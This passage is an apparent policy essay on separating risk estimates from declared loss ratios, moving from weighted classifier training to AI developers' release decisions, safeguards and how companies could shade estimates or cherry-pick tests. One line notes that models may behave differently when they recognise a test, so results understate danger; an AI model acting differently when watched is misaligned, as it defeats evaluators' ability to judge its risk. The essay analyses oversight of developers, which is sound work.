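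Their models assign a probability to each possible label, such as "pneumonia" or "collapsed lung". During training, a model adjusts itself to reduce its loss, which is larger the less probability it gave to the correct label. In *weighted training*, the loss on an X-ray that showed pneumonia counted 99 times as much as the loss on any other. The alternative was to train the model neutrally and adjust its answers afterwards, by multiplying the probability of pneumonia by 99 and rescaling all the probabilities to add up to 100%. With only two labels, an original probability q becomes

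99q / (99q + 1 − q).

The adjustment raises an original probability of 1% to 50%. Choosing the more probable label afterwards is therefore the same as diagnosing pneumonia whenever the original probability is above 1%, which is the break-even probability at 99 to 1.

Autor and colleagues repeated the experiment with other labels in place of pneumonia, training each version five times. They judged both methods by the weighted loss, the very measure that weighted training tries to minimise, and by how good the final classifications were when mistakes on the emphasised label counted 99 times as much. Neutral training with later adjustment did better on average in both the medical and the photographic tasks:

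| Label given 99 times the weight | Reduction in weighted loss | Improvement in classifications |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 7.0% | 5.8% |
| Collapsed lung | 6.2% | 2.3% |
| Enlarged heart | 4.5% | None |
| Infiltration of the lung | 1.4% | None |
| Cat (photographs) | 27.3% | 0.1% |
| Maple tree (photographs) | 15.4% | 0.9% |

For every label here except infiltration, the worst neutral run had a lower weighted loss than the best weighted run. The gains in classification were smaller, because a better probability often leads to the same diagnosis. The later adjustment was essential, since neutral training without it did worse than weighted training in the pneumonia task. The error preference therefore had to be applied at some stage.

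Autor and colleagues explain the result by separating two things a model does in training, learning to tell cases apart and choosing what to answer. Weighting gives the right incentive for choosing but can weaken the incentive to learn. For example, if two groups of patients have a 10% and a 50% chance of pneumonia, a neutral model that learns to tell them apart gives answers 40 percentage points apart. A weighted model should answer about 92% and 99%, only 7 points apart, so it gains little by learning the difference. If pneumonia were the only label that counted, the model could answer "pneumonia" every time without learning to tell patients apart.

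This explanation is less certain than the result. Autor and colleagues acknowledge that weighting can strengthen the incentive to learn at extreme probabilities. For example, patients with a 0.1% and a 1% chance of pneumonia would get weighted answers of 9% and 50%. Only 0.3% of the training X-rays showed pneumonia, so many of the distinctions that mattered may have been in this range.

### From a classifier to a safety team

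The finding applies most directly to filters such as the one OpenAI used to block dangerous biology answers. It suggests training the filter neutrally and setting the cut-off later. Developers could then use the same filter with a strict cut-off for the public and a looser one for vetted scientists, much as Jeffrey's doctor and vet can use the same probability. The benefit may be small for a filter that only answers yes or no. Autor and colleagues report that related work on yes-or-no pneumonia diagnosis found an economically small effect, and they suspect that the problem grows with the number of possible answers.

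Unlike the classifier, a safety team may well work harder when the stakes are higher. Raising every penalty by the same factor would not make the classifier learn more, because engineers would offset the change by making its training steps smaller, whereas an evaluator who dreads overlooking a biological weapon may investigate more thoroughly. But if managers blame evaluators 99 times as much for a miss as for a false alarm, the evaluators can protect themselves by flagging every model with more than a 1% chance of being dangerous. They then have little reason to find out whether the chance is 5% or 50%, which a developer needs to know when choosing between adding safeguards and withholding the model. The study makes this worry more plausible but provides no evidence about people.

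A better argument for separation in organisations, which does not depend on incentives to learn, is that two groups may each apply the same preference. Suppose evaluators allow for a 99 to 1 loss ratio and report a 50% probability of danger when their honest estimate is 1%. If executives take the report at face value and apply a 1% break-even probability, they will restrict any model for which the evaluators' honest estimate is above about 0.01%. The company will behave as if its ratio were 99 × 99, or 9,801 to 1, although nobody in it holds that view. The Federal Reserve may have made a similar mistake in 2021, if its dislike of employment shortfalls also raised its estimate of maximum employment.

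### What the separation demands

One group would estimate the probability that a model is dangerous and define the harm it means. Another would set a loss ratio for each pair of actions and say whose losses it counts. Both would record their figures before the decision. To illustrate with invented figures, OpenAI's evaluators might have reported a 15% chance that ChatGPT agent could meaningfully help a novice make a weapon. The company's board might have declared that leaving safeguards off a dangerous model was 20 times as bad as adding them to a safe one. Safeguards would then have been justified at any probability above 4.8%, so the 15% estimate would have been enough to require them.

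The evaluators would also have to record how they treated ambiguous results and give the estimate under each reasonable treatment. Whether the choice of treatment affects the decision depends on the loss ratio. If one treatment puts the danger at 0.5% and another at 3%, the choice between them changes the decision at a ratio of 99 to 1 but not at 9 to 1.

Managers would need to reward evaluators for accuracy instead of caution. If evaluators are accurate, events they give a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. Evaluators will seldom learn whether a restricted model was dangerous, but they can make forecasts that others can check, such as whether another month of testing will reveal a particular ability.

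The most serious objection is that nobody can record all the choices an evaluation involves. Evaluators make many small judgements about which prompts to try, which odd results to pursue and when to stop, and they usually know which error they would rather not be responsible for. That undeclared preference would affect the final probability, and the official separation would make the result look neutral. Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019), in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, argue that inquiry involves unavoidable trade-offs, which no formal method can resolve. Even a hedged answer involves one, since "between 0.1% and 60%" is less likely to be wrong than "about 2%" but much less useful. Douglas would add that evaluators share responsibility for errors they can foresee. If they know that readers will take "0.5%" to mean "safe", they can't escape that responsibility by saying someone else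 made the decision.

This objection shows that evaluators cannot be perfectly neutral, but a developer can still benefit from separating the two judgements imperfectly. Stamenkovic (2024), in *Straightening the ‘value-laden turn’*, argues that scientists should minimise the influence of outside values when they accept or reject claims, without expecting to exclude it. Outsiders can detect some of that influence when separate judgements are on record, as they are for the dioxin slides. At the middle dose, one group of pathologists found three times as many rats with tumours as another. A second team could likewise classify an AI model's test results independently, which would reveal where the two teams' choices differed but not any leaning they shared.

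## How a declared preference could be gamed

A developer that keeps its estimate of danger separate from its loss ratio can still misreport the estimate. Suppose it has declared a ratio of 99 to 1, which makes its break-even probability 1%, and its evaluators believe a new model has a 1.5% chance of being dangerous. It should restrict the model under its own rule. If it reports 0.9% instead, it can release the model and still appear to have followed the rule.

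### Shading the estimate

A developer could shade an estimate like this without lying outright. It could define danger narrowly enough to exclude two-fifths of the risk, which would turn 1.5% into 0.9%. Its managers could also question the high estimates more closely than the low ones.

A developer that declared a ratio of 99 to 1 but always reported three-fifths of its true risk estimate would release any model it believed had less than a 1.67% chance of being dangerous. An honest developer with a ratio of 59 to 1 would do the same. Underreporting therefore weakens the declared ratio without making it meaningless, but outsiders don't know how much to discount it.

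Outcomes will rarely expose the shading. Treat each release as an independent case, and suppose somebody eventually learns whether the model was dangerous. A statistician wants an 80% chance of catching a developer whose true rate is 1.5%, and at most a 5% chance of wrongly accusing one whose rate really is 0.9%. The number of cases required is

n = [(1.645 × √(0.009 × 0.991) + 0.842 × √(0.015 × 0.985)) / (0.015 − 0.009)]²,

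or about 1,800. (The figures 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal curve and correspond to the 5% and the 80%.) Of 1,800 models, about 16 would be dangerous at the lower rate and 27 at the higher one. A developer that released four major models a year would need 450 years to produce that many cases. In its first 20 releases, the chance of no dangerous model at all is 83% at the lower rate and 74% at the higher one.

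Even a heavily shaded estimate takes a long time to detect. If the developer reported 0.9% when it believed 5%, the statistician would need about 85 cases, or 21 years of releases.

A developer without a declared ratio has no need to understate the risk. It can report a risk of 1.5%, release the model and say that the benefits justify it. Declaring a ratio moves the manipulation to the estimate rather than preventing it, and experts can check the estimate against the test results.

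### Outside estimates and dated predictions

Other people could estimate the same probability from the same evidence. Anthropic could adapt the review procedure in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) by requiring outside reviewers to give a probability, which it does not do now. The reviewers receive its Risk Report with only legally necessary redactions, and Anthropic asks them to publish comments within 30 days. They must not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they may publish any criticism that does not reveal confidential information. These terms are an improvement, since Stelling and colleagues had scored all twelve companies zero on whether they commit not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings.

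Anthropic must get a review only when a report is significantly redacted and covers a model that Anthropic itself has concluded crosses its threshold for automated research, though the Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request one. Anthropic declared in November that it had met the threshold, but it based that declaration on future models, so it is unclear whether the duty has begun. A company that can postpone scrutiny by delaying its own findings has a reason to do so.

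Outside estimates may also be too uncertain to show that a developer has shaded its own. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) warns that numerical risk scores can give a false sense of precision. Three competent teams might honestly estimate 0.4%, 1.5% and 4%, and a developer's 0.9% would then look unremarkable. The developer could promise to use the outside teams' median, here 1.5%, instead of its own figure. But it would then have a reason to pick optimistic teams, so somebody else should approve the choice, as the Trust does at Anthropic.

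Staff are another check, because some of them will know if the company has reported a lower figure than its evaluators believe. Anthropic lets staff report violations anonymously and shares the unredacted report with at least 200 employees. Until July 2026, it shared it with all staff who had regular security clearance. If evaluators recorded their own estimates before discussing them, an auditor could compare those estimates with the published figure. The comparison would show whether the company had overruled its evaluators, but not whether the evaluators had convinced themselves that a low number was right.

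Dated predictions on questions that will soon be settled, such as whether outside testers will get around a model's safeguards within 60 days, would help show whether evaluators are generally honest. If evaluators give a 30% chance to events that happen half the time, about 35 predictions are enough to reveal the bias, by the same standard that required 1,800 cases above. A good record would also earn the developer some trust in its estimates of rarer dangers. But a developer could predict honestly wherever someone will check and skew only the estimate that decides whether a model is released.

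### Cheap talk

A developer could also lie about its loss ratio. Most companies would like people to think them careful, and any of them could announce 999 to 1. Economists call a statement *cheap talk* if making it has no direct consequences for the speaker, it binds nobody and nobody can verify it. In 1982 Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed that cheap talk can still be informative, depending on how closely the speaker's and listener's interests match.

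In a simple version of their model, a developer knows how dangerous its AI system is on a scale from 0 to 100, and every level is equally likely. A regulator hears the developer's report and sets restrictions on the same scale. The regulator wants the restrictions to equal the danger, but the developer wants them 10 points looser. If the regulator believed exact figures, the developer would report a figure 10 points too low, so the regulator can't trust exact figures.

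But the developer can credibly report whether the danger is above or below 70. The regulator then sets restrictions at the average of the reported range, which is 35 for "below" and 85 for "above". If the danger is exactly 70, the developer would like restrictions of 60, which is 25 points from either level. It prefers 35 if the danger is lower and 85 if the danger is higher, so it has no reason to lie.

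The closer the two sides' interests, the more the regulator can learn:

| How much looser the developer wants restrictions | Levels of danger it can credibly distinguish |
|---|---|
| 25 points or more | None |
| 10 points | 2 |
| 5 points | 3 |
| 2 points | 5 |
| No difference | Every level |

A rough statement can therefore be believable when an exact one is not. If nobody can check a developer's ratio, readers may learn no more from "99 to 1" than from "strongly cautious". If every developer gains equally from seeming cautious, all of them will announce high ratios and readers will learn nothing.

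Developers do have some reasons to be truthful, because investors and customers may read their declarations as well as regulators. A very high ratio may worry investors, or customers who can't tolerate long delays. A developer that dislikes false alarms may also want to attract customers who share that preference, and the easiest way to do that is to declare it.

A declared ratio is more than an empty claim once outsiders can compare it with the developer's risk estimates and decisions. A developer that declared 999 to 1 would have to restrict any model with more than a 0.1% chance of being dangerous. Few could plausibly claim that a powerful new model was safer than that, so a developer that exaggerated its ratio would soon find it hard to act on.

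### Choosing the tests and the effort

Charles Goodhart, who objected to central banks announcing a λ, made an observation about monetary statistics in 1975 that became known as *Goodhart's law*. In its popular form, the law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. For example, if a developer may release a model only when the estimated danger is below 1%, its staff have a reason to look for evidence that lowers the estimate.

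A developer can game a declared preference without altering any results, by running several tests and relying on the most favourable. Suppose five tests each wrongly clear 10% of dangerous models, and their mistakes are independent. A developer that ran all five and relied on the most favourable result would wrongly clear 41% of dangerous models.

Evaluators can also test too little. Suppose a dangerous model succeeds at a harmful task in 2% of attempts, and a safe model never does. Ten attempts would have only an 18% chance of revealing the ability, compared with 98% for 200 attempts. If all ten failed, the developer could truthfully report that it had seen no sign of danger.

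A declared ratio makes this harder, provided the evaluators interpret their results correctly. If they began with a 5% estimate, ten failures should lower it only to 4.1%. They would need 82 failures in a row to get below 1%, so declaring 99 to 1 commits the developer to a minimum amount of testing. The developer could still cheat by assuming that a dangerous model would succeed in 10% of attempts, in which case 16 failures would be enough, but a specialist could challenge that specific assumption.

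The usual defence against this is to write the test plan in advance. Evaluators would tell an outside body which tests they planned to run, how many attempts there would be and how each result would change their estimate. They could add tests later but would have to report all the planned ones. OpenAI already does part of this by deciding beforehand which scores on its automated tests indicate that a model may have reached a capability threshold, though it then makes a broader judgement that can depart from the scores.

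The first version of Anthropic's policy prescribed tests in advance, including how much computing power to spend on drawing out a model's abilities. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced these rules with a general duty to match the effort it expected from attackers. It explained that fixed tests could miss new dangers or be too strict, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand.

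Those are good reasons not to fix a plan a year ahead, but they hardly apply to a plan fixed a week before testing. A developer could still try the tests privately first and register only those its model passed. Estimates clustered just under 1% would be a warning sign, like the drug trial results just on the favourable side of the significance threshold. But with only a few releases a year, a cluster would be hard to distinguish from chance. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, so the results can understate the danger even when the plan is well chosen.

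### Rivals who know when a developer will wait

Rivals can adjust to a declared preference, much as workers and firms may raise wages and prices once they know which error a central bank most wants to avoid. If a developer declares a ratio of 99 to 1 and publishes an estimate of the danger at 3%, its rivals know that it won't release the model until it has cut the danger by two-thirds. If that usually takes three months, a rival has about that long to release first and sign up customers, which could speed up the race. A more cautious rival might instead slow down and use the time for further testing, since it need not worry about being beaten.

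Delayed disclosure would remove most of this advantage. The developer could give its estimate to an auditor before deciding and publish it six months later. It could also publish a *hash* right away, a short code computed from the document, so anyone could later check that the document had not changed. The ratio could stay public, because rivals can't tell from the ratio alone how long the developer will wait. But the public could not dispute the estimate before release, and six months may be too late if the model helps someone make a biological weapon.

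### When others release first

Some developers' policies explicitly take rivals' actions into account. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if another company develops or releases a comparably dangerous system with weaker ones. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause when OpenAI introduced it. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the framework containing this clause in August 2026, so the clause may change.

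Anthropic used to have a similar clause. Stelling and colleagues quote its reasoning that if another developer had already created the danger, the additional risk from Anthropic "would be small". The current policy instead lists situations in which rivals' conduct *obliges* Anthropic to be careful. The main clauses differ in what happens when the facts about rivals are unclear:

| Policy | Condition | Consequence | If the facts are unclear |
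|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A rival has a comparable model with weaker safeguards | May lower its own safeguards | Safeguards stay |
| Anthropic, when ahead | Clear evidence that no rival will soon have a highly capable model | Must delay until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained | No duty to delay |
| Anthropic, with careful rivals | Strong evidence that all rivals with such models can make that argument | Must match their precautions, delaying if necessary | No duty to delay |

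Under its clause, OpenAI would err towards caution when in doubt about rivals, while Anthropic would err towards going ahead under its two clauses, the reverse of its old rule for ASL-3. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know whether its conditions apply, and says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

Rivals could exploit both policies. Anthropic's duty to delay when ahead lasts only while it believes it has a significant lead, so a rival could end the delay by hinting that its own model was nearly ready. If a rival had no safeguards, OpenAI's clause would let OpenAI keep very weak ones, unless OpenAI judged that doing so meaningfully increased the overall risk.

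Anthropic says it avoids unconditional promises because if careful developers pause and others don't, those with the weakest protections set the pace. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, who saw little sense in unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". The argument is fair, since a false alarm does more harm if a less careful company takes the lead. It is also convenient, because every developer can say the same about its competitors.

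### How marginal risk moves the baseline

*Marginal risk* is the risk that a model adds to what other models already pose. It is the right quantity to use for a single decision, because a developer cannot prevent harm that would happen anyway. But every release raises the baseline for the next one.

In an invented example, four developers each have a model ready without full safeguards. The first has a loss ratio of 19 to 1 and the others have declared 99 to 1. Once one such model is available, each further one adds less risk:

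| Release | Yearly chance of catastrophe before | After | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| First developer | 0.5% | 3.0% | 2.5 points |
| Second developer | 3.0% | 3.8% | 0.8 points |
| Third developer | 3.8% | 4.6% | 0.8 points |
| Fourth developer | 4.6% | 5.4% | 0.8 points |

The first developer's break-even probability is 5%, so it accepts an added risk of 2.5 points. The other three have a break-even probability of 1%, so they would not have gone first. But once the first model is out, each can add 0.8 points without breaking its rule. Together they add 2.4 points, almost as much as the first developer did, even though all four estimated honestly and followed their ratios.

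The calculation assumes that the other developers would release their models regardless. If the second developer's release prompts the third and fourth to release theirs, its decision adds 2.4 points and is not allowed under its own ratio. Anthropic defines marginal risk analysis by reference to the risks that other systems "unavoidably" pose. Outsiders should examine whether those risks are unavoidable.

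One remedy is to publish total risk alongside marginal risk. Anthropic has promised to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the industry's total. GovAI points out that the company can use this to signal that it considers the industry's risk unacceptable, even while it proceeds. If marginal risk plays a major part in the decision to proceed, the board and the Trust must approve the report. These rules make the reasoning visible but don't prevent the total risk from rising.

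Another remedy is to hold the baseline constant. Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons concerns whether a model could replace scarce experts whom a team would otherwise need. One example of "otherwise" in the threshold is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Rivals can't raise that baseline by releasing new models. However, a comparison with 2023 is a poor guide to how much harm the developer would prevent by withholding a model today.

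Common rules could stop the first release as well as the later ones. Anthropic thinks outside bodies should ideally judge the safety arguments of all leading developers, and on 30 November 2026 OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed a starting point for shared standards. Until such rules are compulsory, the least cautious developer can opt out and release first.

### Making a declaration costly to break

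A developer can also change its declared ratio when it becomes inconvenient. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by someone at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, points out that the company could always revise its policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. A commenter on the post objected that a promise to pause is no commitment "if you can simply change the commitment any time".

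Anthropic has to publish a revised policy by the day it takes effect, so it can make a change without advance notice. A developer could instead promise never to apply a lower ratio to a model it was already testing, but it could still lower the ratio just before testing began. Stating the ratio as an exact figure would make a cut harder to disguise, because a drop from 99 to 49 is obvious, while a change from "very cautious" to "appropriately cautious" is easy to explain away.

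A financial penalty would make the declaration more credible. Suppose a developer has declared a ratio of 99 to 1, but its real ratio is 19 to 1. Restricting a safe model costs it $200 million, and releasing a dangerous one costs it $3.8 billion. If a model has a 2% chance of being dangerous, the developer expects to lose $76 million by releasing it and $196 million by restricting it, so breaking its declared rule saves $120 million. The saving is largest, at almost $160 million, when the chance of danger is just over 1%.

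If the developer had agreed to forfeit $160 million whenever it released a model above 1%, it would gain nothing by breaking the rule. A developer whose real ratio was 99 to 1 would lose nothing by signing the same agreement, because it would not want to release such a model anyway. A developer's willingness to sign would therefore be evidence of its real preference.

But the penalty also makes shading more profitable, since reporting 0.9% instead of 1.5% would now save the developer $160 million. So someone else would have to supply the probability that triggers the payment, and few companies would stake that much on outside estimates that might range from 0.4% to 4%. They might accept a smaller penalty, such as an automatic 30-day delay whenever the median outside estimate exceeded the break-even probability. A month's delay might not deter a determined developer, but it would give critics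 time to examine the estimate before the release.
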